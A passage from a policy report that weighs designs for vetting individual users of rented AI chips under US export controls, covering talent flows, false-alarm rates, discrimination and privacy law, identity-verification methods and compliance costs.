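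Figures for individual companies vary widely. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. On a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab, half came from China. All of these figures overstate how many people a nationality rule would cover, because a researcher with a Beijing degree may now be an American citizen.

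### Anyone can be given a login

Checking an account holder achieves little if it can give a login to whomever it likes. Tan expects checks under remote-access rules to extend to end users, and the think tank FDD's worry about Chinese universities with military ties also supports checking them. An American university will pass any check on its own identity, and an email from one professor can then be enough to get a login for a colleague at one of those Chinese universities.

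Checking the account holder already establishes who pays and who is liable. It would also have been enough for the large rentals by Chinese companies in Southeast Asia and Japan. A provider must normally get users' names from the account holder, so a duty to identify users would work better against carelessness, such as a university never asking where its guests work, than against deceit by a front company.

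Universities are the account holders most likely to be careless, because they have many users and loose ties to some of them. The average computer science department in the Taulbee survey has about 130 doctoral and 455 master's students. There are also visitors, postdocs and outside co-authors, and some keep a working login after they leave.

However, foreign students are among the best-documented people on an American campus, because the university must report their enrolment and address to a federal database. It has no such record of a remote guest in Beijing who never needed a visa. Loose affiliation is therefore a good reason to check remote guests and close old accounts, but it gives little reason to check every foreign student again.

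The North Korean IT workers are another argument for checking individuals, but checking names or nationalities would not have exposed those who used Americans' identities. Employers would have had to verify that the person on the video call was the person in the documents, and to do this for everyone who claimed to be a citizen. The cases support better identity checks at hiring, but not a special check on foreigners who use rented chips.

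### Do users carry results home?

A foreign user may return home with what they have learned or made. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading AI researchers who had studied in China and were working at US institutions in 2019. Ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. Two of them founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023.

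The Hoover Institution studied the 356 people who wrote seven DeepSeek papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States went back to China. This is weak evidence about foreign researchers in general, because people who stayed in America were unlikely to become DeepSeek authors. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 87 of the 100 researchers were still at US institutions. NCSES finds that about 84% of Chinese citizens with US doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States about ten years after graduating.

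Over half of the DeepSeek authors had never had an affiliation outside China, so no check on users of American computers would have affected them. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the Hoover study's argument that the United States can no longer close the talent gap through visa curbs or export controls alone.

Predicting who will leave is also hard. Hoover found that the length of a researcher's stay in the United States did not meaningfully predict whether they returned, so an official might learn little from how settled someone was. A returning researcher's most valuable asset is usually skill, which a limit on computing time would reduce only slowly.

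The argument is much stronger for the professor in case C than for the engineer in case A, because the professor already works in Beijing and will presumably use the results there. If he and his American host publish everything, other Chinese researchers can use the work anyway, and the fundamental research exclusion reflects that reasoning. But researchers don't always publish a model's weights along with the paper. If training the model took three weeks on 512 chips, the professor may take home a model that his colleagues could not easily reproduce.

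### How many false alarms would there be?

Most of the people checked would pose no risk, which makes even a fairly accurate check unreliable. Suppose that 10,000 foreign users have access to rented chips and that 10 of them secretly work for a restricted Chinese company. A check catches 80% of the culprits and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. (These figures are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

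The check flags 8 of the 10 culprits, but also 5% of the 9,990 innocent users, or about 500 people. Fewer than 2% of the flagged users are culprits. If each case took ten hours to clear, the work would take one investigator about two and a half years.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show:

| Illustrative check | Culprits found | False alarms | Share of flagged users who are culprits |
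|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 of 10 | 500 | 1 in 64 |
| Same, but culprits hide better and it catches 20% | 2 of 10 | 500 | 1 in 251 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 8 of 10 | 50 | 1 in 7 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5%, but covers only 200 users with large jobs, 5 of them culprits | 4 of 10 | 10 | 2 in 7 |
| Flags every Chinese citizen (29% of users), assuming all culprits are Chinese | 10 of 10 | 2,890 | 1 in 290 |

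Flagging by citizenship finds every culprit in this example only because the example assumes that none has another passport. It also leaves investigators with 2,900 people to look into, which barely narrows the search. Checking only large jobs cuts false alarms by 98%. This leaves half of the culprits unchecked, but they matter least because they use little computing power.

Supporters of checks can fairly reply that a false alarm need not do much harm. If a flag only leads to a phone call to the employer, making 500 calls to find eight culprits may be reasonable. The harm is greater if a flag suspends someone's access for weeks. A provider might also refuse flagged users outright, since losing one user costs it less than a possible export violation.

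### Employers, passports and fronts

An employee's work normally belongs to the employer, so in case A requiring a licence for the engineer would restrict an American company's use of American computing. BIS accepted similar reasoning when it exempted the regular employees of US and allied companies from the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

Employees sometimes betray their employers. Linwei Ding copied documents at Google, and a rule about who may run jobs on a chip would not have stopped him. A dishonest engineer could also run a private job on the company's account. Her employer is best placed to notice this, because it gets the bill and knows what she should be working on.

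Nationality is a poor guide to who is dishonest. The 2007 advisory committee on deemed exports called the government's criteria for judging loyalty superficial. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a later series of prominent indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

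The survey measured perceptions, and failed prosecutions do not prove that nobody was spying. But federal investigators can get subpoenas and search warrants, and they still accused people whose cases failed. A university IT office or a cloud provider would have far less information for judging its users.

Defenders of a nationality test can point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese citizens, but not Canadians, to support the Chinese state's intelligence work. But in practice, a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be more exposed to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose close relatives all live in California.

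Determined evaders can also get around a check that applies only to foreign users by recruiting a US citizen, such as Christina Chapman, who helped the North Korean workers. The check would make American accomplices more valuable.

Recruiting an accomplice has drawbacks, however, because the accomplice wants money, may talk, and can go to prison. If users had to sign a statement about whom they work for, prosecutors could charge someone with lying, which is often easier than proving what a computing job was for. This reply is sound, but it supports asking all users, including citizens, whom they work for.

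### Would strict rules drive researchers away?

In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) considers openness the main advantage of the American research system and argues that recent restrictions have narrowed it. He concedes that limiting access may weaken China, so the question is which country loses more.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, 69% of elite AI researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Carnegie suggests that China's booming job market and tighter US visa rules caused the increase, but does not separate their effects. Lead author Damien Ma has since urged the United States to revoke President Trump's first-term order restricting Chinese graduate students, according to 凤凰网.

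Other policies make the United States less attractive to foreign researchers. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas. Compared with that fee, a form to fill in before using a cluster would be a small deterrent. But Sheehan and Zhuang count access to the best chips among America's main advantages over China, so a rule that kept foreign researchers off those chips would remove one reason to come. A rule could also discourage people who would pass the check. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a researcher who left Anthropic partly because of the company's statements about China.

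The effects so far are uneven. NCSES finds that the number of foreign master's students in science and engineering fell 24% between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, but Indian students account for most of the decline. The number of Chinese doctoral students, who are more likely to do AI research, stayed at about 38,000. That total includes people who arrived years ago, so it would respond slowly to a change in new arrivals. Among the departments that answered the Taulbee survey every year, 1,446 students of all nationalities began computer science doctorates in 2025, down from 1,714 in 2021.

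Researchers who have already settled seem less likely to leave. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 87 researchers stayed despite years of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and suspicion of espionage. Strict checks would probably deter students who have yet to choose a country the most.

Tan notes that vetting end users might also lead data centers in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, because providers would bear most of the cost. This risk seems limited for now because, as Tan acknowledges, China has a severe shortage of AI chips for export. The risk would grow if Chinese production caught up.

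### What universities have argued

In 1985, American universities openly fought the attempt to bar Soviet-bloc scholars from supercomputers. University associations seem to have made no comparable statement recently about foreign students' access to rented AI chips. They have argued about visas and enrolment instead.

The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (August 2026) reported fewer foreign applications and fewer offers of admission for master's and doctoral programmes, and said the declines "put U.S. innovation at risk". The Association of American Universities emphasises how many of the country's computer scientists were born abroad and how many foreign graduates stay. Stewart and Waits (2025) argue that foreign students fill gaps in fields such as computer science that American students are too few to fill.

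The associations could easily extend these arguments to computing. A doctoral student in machine learning can't finish many kinds of thesis without the university's cluster, so denying access would amount to barring the student from parts of the degree. A licence that took months to get would be nearly as bad for a student on a two-year master's course.

Their evidence does not show that a lighter check would keep students away. AAU cites a survey in which 54% of current foreign students said they would not have enrolled without the right to work temporarily in the United States after graduating. That right affects a student's income and career much more than a question about employers and funding would. Universities also have a financial interest in enrolling foreign students. According to PBS, most foreign students pay higher tuition and receive no financial aid, and foreign graduate enrolment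 fell 12% in autumn 2025.

### Discrimination law

An American employer that wants to check its users has to be careful about whom it asks and why, because the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The act's protection against citizenship discrimination covers citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary visas, such as the engineer in case A. She is still protected against national origin discrimination, so a company that kept Chinese visa holders off its cluster but admitted French ones would risk a claim.

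The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers that export rules "don't contain employment or hiring requirements". An employer may ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status to find out whether it needs a licence, but the department advises asking only workers whose jobs involve controlled items and telling them why. It also advises keeping the check and its documents separate from the Form I-9 process, in which every new employee shows permission to work.

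General Motors required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment until at least September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource*. Permanent residents need no export licence, so the company had no reason to ask for the passport. From 2019 to 2021, it also merged its export check with the I-9 process and demanded unnecessary documents from new foreign employees. It agreed to pay $365,000, retrain its staff, change its policies and accept monitoring.

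The department announced the settlement and the first version of its guidance on April 18, 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. *Minimizing Discrimination Risks In Export Control Compliance* (Shin, Gorman and Lamy, 2023) mentions recent actions against a range of companies besides General Motors over job advertisements, hiring and checks on permission to work.

Running a job on a controlled chip generally doesn't give the user controlled technology, so export controls give an employer little reason to demand a passport from every engineer with a cloud login. The employer would have a stronger justification if BIS required licences for individual users, because the law allows employers to treat workers differently by citizenship where a regulation requires it. That exception would cover only what the regulation required. A company that excluded all its Chinese-born staff to be safe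 would still risk breaking the law, since many of them are citizens or permanent residents.

Universities face a similar limit with students, because federal civil-rights law bars discrimination by national origin in programmes that receive federal money. A cloud provider is less exposed to employment law, since it does not employ its customers' staff. If it made customers stop Chinese citizens from using its chips, the customers would bear most of the legal risk.

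### Privacy law when user data crosses borders

Privacy law would do little to stop an American employer from checking staff in the United States, which has no general federal privacy statute. Privacy law matters more when a foreign customer has to send its users' details to an American provider.

Suppose a German company rents chips from AWS, and BIS requires AWS to record the name, nationality and location of each of the company's 200 engineers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the company needs a legal basis for handing over this data. A legal obligation can serve as that basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American regulation doesn't count. The engineers' consent would rarely be valid either, because employees can't freely refuse a request from their employer.

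The company would probably have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in renting the chips, that this interest outweighs the engineers' interest in privacy, and that it is sending no more data than necessary. It might be able to justify a list of the five people who can start large jobs, but would have more trouble justifying a list of all 200.

It also needs a lawful way to send the data to the United States. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for such transfers, in 2015 and 2020, because it thought US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A lower EU court upheld their successor in September 2025. A rule designed to pass users' identities to American security agencies would give opponents of that arrangement a new argument.

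The conflict is sharper in case B because China's Personal Information Protection Law forbids organisations to give personal data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. If an American company hires its contractor through an agency in Shenzhen and BIS asks for his file, the Shenzhen agency may have to choose between losing its American client and breaking Chinese law.

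## Who could check individual users, and how?

Account holders can check most individual users more easily than cloud providers can, because they already employ or enrol them. Providers are better at measuring how much compute each customer uses. Neither can easily find out who a job is really for. A dishonest account holder, such as the front company in case D, can also defeat any check that relies on its own records.

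### What each method proves

A personal login is weak evidence by itself of who is using an account, because anyone who knows the password can use it. The evidence is better if the customer links the login to its staff directory, as AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends. Each session is then tied to a person whose identity papers the employer has normally seen, and the login stops working when the employer removes that person from the directory. The provider still has to trust the directory, which a front company can fill with invented people.

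A hardware security key, which AWS and Microsoft both accept, is a small device that makes a login harder to steal. It holds a secret code and proves to the login page that it has the code without revealing it. This shows that the right device is present, but not who is holding it. An American who keeps a company laptop at home for a North Korean worker could keep the key there too and touch it whenever the worker needs to log in.

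An identity document combined with a live check is the best evidence of who someone is. The user photographs a passport or similar document and takes a selfie, and a verification company compares the two. This should stop someone who has only a stolen scan. But it establishes the person's identity only on the day of the check, and somebody else may use the login the next day. It also doesn't show whom the person works for, and it may not show nationality, because a foreigner living in the United States can have an American driver's licence.

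Network addresses are weak evidence of location, but they can reveal contradictions. If one login connects from Ohio and Shanghai within the same hour, two people are probably sharing it or one person is disguising their location.

A customer can link activity in AWS's usage log to a person by requiring a "source identity" label for each session. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, a user can't change the label during the session, and it stays with them if they switch to another role. But the customer decides what the label says, and it may identify an application instead of a person. The log also omits the label when one of AWS's own services acts on the person's behalf.

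Measuring the size of a workload doesn't show who is responsible for it. Heim and Egan describe several signs that a provider could use to identify the type of workload without reading a customer's files. A large training job needs many closely connected chips, which constantly exchange data with each other and send little outside the cluster. A finished model that serves the public sends a steady flow of answers to many different addresses, and its traffic may dip at night. These signs can't distinguish the professor in case C from an American colleague who is training a similar model.

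### Shared keys, automated jobs and whole servers

When several people share an access key, the log shows only which key they used. A customer can prevent this by issuing short-lived credentials to individuals, but the provider can't easily tell whether the customer has done so.

Programs start many jobs, and providers apply different security rules to programs than to people. Since October 2025, Microsoft's cloud has required people to give a second proof of identity, such as a code or a security key, before they create or change machines. According to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*, this requirement does not apply to "workload identities", the accounts that programs use. The exemption is sensible because a program can't pass a face check or touch a security key. But it means a strict check on people can leave out the account that rents the chips.

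AI agents make individual users harder to check. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve a model, and the agent decides to rent 100 chips overnight. The engineer is still the actual user, because she directs the work, but the log may record only the agent's credential. The customer could name a responsible person for each agent, but an engineer who supervises dozens of agents may know very little about any particular job.

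A customer that rents a whole server can install its own operating system and create its own logins, so the provider knows which customer rented the server but not who connects to it. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which Heim and Egan say can make it technically impossible for the provider to observe a customer's activity. In both cases the provider can still count chip-hours for the bill, so it could enforce a limit on how much compute a customer uses even where it could not check individual users.

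### What providers and research centers do now

Large cloud companies leave most checks on individuals to their customers. Under its standard agreement, AWS can suspend a single user, and a customer must immediately suspend any user it knows has caused a breach. If an outsider brings a claim over what a user did, the customer must defend AWS and pay for the time AWS staff spend answering related subpoenas, so customers already have some financial reason to know their users.

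Publicly funded research computing is stricter. ACCESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives American researchers time on supercomputers and clusters around the country. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), each person has a single ID, accepts the rules again every year and may not share the account. Users also may not let an automated process use their credentials unless they started it themselves, so each job should be traceable to a person.

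The researcher who leads a project does much of the checking. She must vet everyone she adds, attest that each ID belongs to the intended person, and remove people who should no longer have access. Users must also give an institutional email address that matches their stated affiliation. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) rules out Gmail and Yahoo addresses. An institutional address is decent evidence that someone is affiliated with a university, but it doesn't show whether they also work somewhere else.

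ACCESS looks at affiliation instead of nationality. A notice from ACCESS (2025) bars users "associated with" state sponsors of terrorism or with organizations on the Entity List or several other government lists of foreign companies and institutions. A professor at Beihang University, which is on the Entity List, therefore could not join a project, but one at an unlisted university in Beijing generally could. The notice doesn't define "associated", so it is unclear whether a recent graduate of Beihang would be excluded.

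ACCESS also requires a foreign researcher outside the United States to have an eligible US-based project lead, who must have a substantive role and not "simply serve as a proxy for a foreign researcher". Researchers must be prepared to publish their work, and reviewers look more closely at larger requests. There seem to be no public figures on how often these checks exclude anyone.

These checks require little personal data. ACCESS asks for enough to identify each user uniquely and keep the system secure, according to its *Privacy Policy*.

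Other research centers also rely on sponsors. Penn State ICDS's *P030* allows "sponsored guests", who have no current affiliation with the university but work closely with one of its lead researchers. The professor in case C might get a login this way. At Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputer center, project leads or their proxies must maintain users' accounts, including approvals for foreign nationals, under a policy addendum from ALCF (2026).

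Anthropic is an example of a provider that checks users itself, although its customers use finished models and do not rent chips. It began requiring identity documents and selfies for some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users need a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

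Anthropic also verifies some organisations. The person acting for the organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and shows their own identity document. This confirms who completed the form, but it doesn't identify the organisation's other users. Anthropic doesn't accept employee badges or student cards, which is reasonable because they are easier to forge than passports, but the accepted documents don't show who the person works for.

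### Verify only the account holder

The simplest design is for the provider to check the party that signs the contract, as BIS proposed for foreign customers in 2024. The provider is liable if it does not. It receives the customer's business details and owners' names, but no staff records. The customer remains responsible under its contract for what its users do.

Heim and Egan proposed that providers also collect details of a customer's "key personnel", to make it harder for customers to hide their identity behind shell companies. They did not define the term. It might include the head of a company's AI research, but it is very unlikely to include every engineer who can start a job.

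This design costs the least because the provider checks each customer once, no matter how many people use the account. It would also catch Chinese companies that rent in their own names, which account for nearly all of the known compute. It fails when an acceptable customer gives a login to someone the government would want to keep out, or when the customer is a front company and the provider doesn't discover who controls it.

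### Have the account holder keep a register

In the second design, the account holder keeps a list of its users and certifies that the list is correct. Nobody seems to have proposed this for cloud customers in general, so the version described here is this report's own analysis.

PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* notes that BIS's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires exporters to give BIS lists of certain remote end users. This is similar to a register of individual users, though the lists probably name organisations rather than people.

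An account holder might keep a register of each user's name, employer, country of residence and reason for access, and give each person a permanent ID number. It would require users to enter that number as their source identity before starting a job on advanced chips, so that the number appeared in the provider's log. It would also name a person responsible for each program or AI agent that can rent chips. Each year, a senior officer would certify in writing that the register was complete. If BIS had questions about a job, the account holder would have a few days to identify the person whose number was logged.

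The account holder would be liable for a false or careless certificate, and the provider only if it ignored clear signs that something was wrong. Most personal data would stay with the account holder, so the register would be easier to reconcile with European privacy law than a duty to send every engineer's details to an American provider. Most of the cost would fall on organisations with many guests, because they have good records on employees and students but not on outsiders.

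A front company could register real Americans who never use the chips. An honest university's register could also be wrong, because professors forget to report that visitors have left. Audits would help with both problems. An auditor could pick 50 ID numbers from the provider's log and ask to speak to the people they belong to. Someone whose ID was used to train a language model for three weeks should be able to explain how they did it.

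### Have the provider verify heavy users

Providers could verify every user who exceeds a certain amount of compute. The best-known proposal for checks above a threshold, by Heim and Egan, would verify customers, their owners and their key personnel. Extending those checks to each user is this report's own analysis, although Tan expects that providers will have to verify end users if BIS regulates remote access.

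Heim and Egan supported an initial threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. The provider would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before passing the identity check, the provider would cut off access. The same mechanism could work for individual users if the provider could tell them apart.

The provider would be liable if it let an unverified person run a large job. The provider or a verification company would hold copies of passports and selfies from another organisation's staff, so this design would move more sensitive data than a register would. A company training a secret model might also object to telling its provider which researchers are working on it.

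The total cost could still be modest. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that customer checks cost financial companies in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022, but point out that those checks apply to every customer. Very few customers would reach 10^26 operations. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. They did not estimate a cost per person checked.

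Their reassurance about costs depends on this very high threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly 4% of what a run of 10^26 operations would need. To catch the 512-chip job described earlier, the threshold would have to be more than 250 times lower than 10^26. More people would then need to be checked, though they would still be a small share of all cloud users.

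Users could evade the check by splitting work among several providers. Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare their lists of customers near the threshold through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both lists. This would catch a customer that used the same name with every provider, but not one that set up a different company for each, unless the providers also compared the companies' owners.

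Verified users could also let someone else direct their work. The professor in case C could pass an identity check with his genuine passport. The provider would learn his name and probably his nationality, but would have to ask the American university to find out where he works.

### License users by nationality

BIS could require a licence before certain foreign persons use advanced chips, as it does before they receive controlled technology. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would allow, but not require, such a rule for remote users. No supporter of the bill seems to have asked for licences for individual employees, so the details of how those licences would work are also this report's own analysis.

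The Commerce Department came close to this design with its 2026 order on transferring two Anthropic models to foreign nationals. IAPS notes that Anthropic then shut off access to the models. A provider that doesn't know its users' nationalities may have no other quick way to comply.

If BIS followed the deemed-export rule, the employer or university that supplied the login would be liable and would have to send BIS the user's passport, visa and résumé. BIS could instead make the provider liable, but the provider would then have to get the same documents from its customer.

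Delay would probably be a bigger burden than paperwork. Latham & Watkins already suggest that companies plan for losing cloud access temporarily while a licence application is pending. Such a wait would probably be harder on a doctoral student, who usually can't give her thesis to someone else, than on a company, which could give the job to another engineer.

This design would miss a US citizen secretly working for a Chinese company, and a front company could exploit that gap by hiring one. It would also produce many false alarms and risk discrimination claims. It would treat two engineers of the same nationality alike, even if one trained a model for a Texas company and the other sent a model to Beijing, unless BIS distinguished between them when reviewing their applications.

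### Ask whom the job is for

The fifth design depends on who benefits from the job. The Bureau of Industry and Security already applies a version of this test to foreign data centers. Its November rule covers large amounts of computing power provided "to or for" a company headquartered in China or another listed place. Extending the test to American data centers, or to individuals who benefit from a job, is this report's own analysis.

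A U.S. Senate bill on access to a shared research-computing resource would exclude any individual, regardless of nationality, who is employed by a listed foreign country or authorised to act on its behalf. A Chinese student at an American university would normally be eligible, but a professor at a public university in Beijing might not be, depending on whether Congress considers such a university part of the Chinese state.

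A provider or account holder could apply a beneficiary test by asking who pays for the job, who decides what to train, who will own the resulting model and who will receive a copy. In case A, the answer to all four questions is the American employer. In case C, the American university pays, the Beijing professor decides what to train, and both may keep a copy, so the rule would have to specify which answer matters most.

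Basing the rule on who receives a copy of the model seems best if the government is worried about what a Chinese organisation can do with it. An exception for published models would make sense, perhaps with a deadline for publication so that nobody can qualify just by saying they intend to publish.

The provider would receive a short statement about the job and wouldn't need everyone's passport. For most jobs this would take little work, but a doubtful answer might take days to investigate. The person who signs the statement would be liable for lying, and the provider would be liable if it ignored evidence that the statement was false. Under the November rule, the exporter or data center needs the licence, so much of the risk already falls on the companies that control the chips.

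People can lie about whom a job is for as easily as they can lie about their names, but the first lie may be harder to maintain because money and results have to change hands. The provider might notice payments from an unfamiliar company in Hong Kong, or a file the size of a large model going to Shenzhen as soon as training ends. A careful front company would avoid both by paying from an American bank account and downloading the model to an American office first.

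### An example: a university with 3,000 users

Suppose a US university rents its computing cluster from a cloud provider and has given logins to 3,000 people. The threshold is 100,000 H100 chip-hours per user per year, about two-fifths of the total for the 512-chip job. Twenty people exceed it. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The 3,000 users include 150 guests from outside the university and 400 citizens of D:5 countries, mostly China, who do not have green cards. The 20 heavy users include two of the guests and three of these D:5 citizens. Checking an existing record takes five minutes, and verifying a person or statement from scratch takes one hour. Preparing a licence application or investigating a doubtful statement takes ten hours.

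| Design | Users checked | Work involved | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder only | 0 | One check on the university | Under 1 hour |
| Register of all users | 3,000 | 2,850 existing records, 150 guests | About 390 hours |
| Register of heavy users only | 20 | 18 existing records, 2 guests | About 4 hours |
| Provider verifies heavy users | 20 | 20 identity checks | 20 hours |
| Nationality licences for all users | 3,000 | 3,000 status checks, 400 applications | 4,250 hours |
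| Nationality licences for heavy users only | 20 | 20 status checks, 3 applications | About 32 hours |
| Beneficiary test for heavy users | 20 | 20 statements, 2 investigations | 40 hours |

The threshold affects the amount of work much more than the choice of design does. Licensing by nationality takes about 130 times as much work when it applies to everyone, but when it applies only to heavy users it takes roughly as long as the beneficiary test. The main objections to it would then be the delay for three researchers and the unequal treatment, rather than the administrative work.

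Without a threshold, the licensing system might receive more applications than it could process. The university's 400 applications would equal more than a third of the 1,056 deemed-export applications BIS received nationwide in fiscal year 2007.

The figure of 20 hours for checks by the provider is somewhat misleading because it leaves out the university's work. If all jobs pass through the university's queue, the provider may see only one very large customer rather than individual users. The university would then have to measure each person's use and tell the provider which 20 people to verify, which is much of the work of keeping a register.

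Who gets checked also depends on the threshold. At Heim and Egan's 10^26 operations, the provider would check nobody at this university, because a training run would need about 70 million chip-hours to reach it. BIS's November threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s at once, would probably not single out any of the 20 users either. To catch the 512-chip job on H100s, a government would need a limit about a third below BIS's and far below Heim and Egan's.

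### The four cases under the five designs

The table is based on the assumptions that the 512-chip job exceeds the threshold and runs in the United States, and that the beneficiary test restricts jobs for Chinese organisations. The nationality rule requires licences for Chinese citizens without green cards.

The designs differ most in case A, where licensing by nationality would restrict an American company's own work and the beneficiary test would not. In case D, all five designs depend partly on what the front company discloses. The beneficiary test has one advantage there, because it makes the arrangement itself unlawful, even if the front company hires an American with a valid passport to run the jobs.

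| Case | Account holder only | User register | Provider verifies heavy users | Nationality licence | Beneficiary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese engineer at a US company in the US | User not identified | Employer lists her | Provider confirms her identity | Licence needed | No restriction, because the job is for her US employer |
| B: Contractor in China for a US company | User not identified | Company lists him, but may depend on an agency for his details | Provider confirms his identity, if Chinese privacy law doesn't prevent it | Licence needed if he is a Chinese citizen | No restriction if only the US company gets the model |
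| C: Beijing professor with a US university login | User not identified | University lists him and his employer, if it asks | Provider confirms his identity, but not his employer | Licence needed | Restricted if he takes an unpublished model back to his university |
| D: US front company for a Chinese firm | Owners identified only if the front is honest or the provider investigates | Front can list Americans who do not run the jobs | Provider confirms whoever the front puts forward | Licence needed for the firm's Chinese engineers, but the front can hide them | Restricted, but someone has to discover the Chinese firm |
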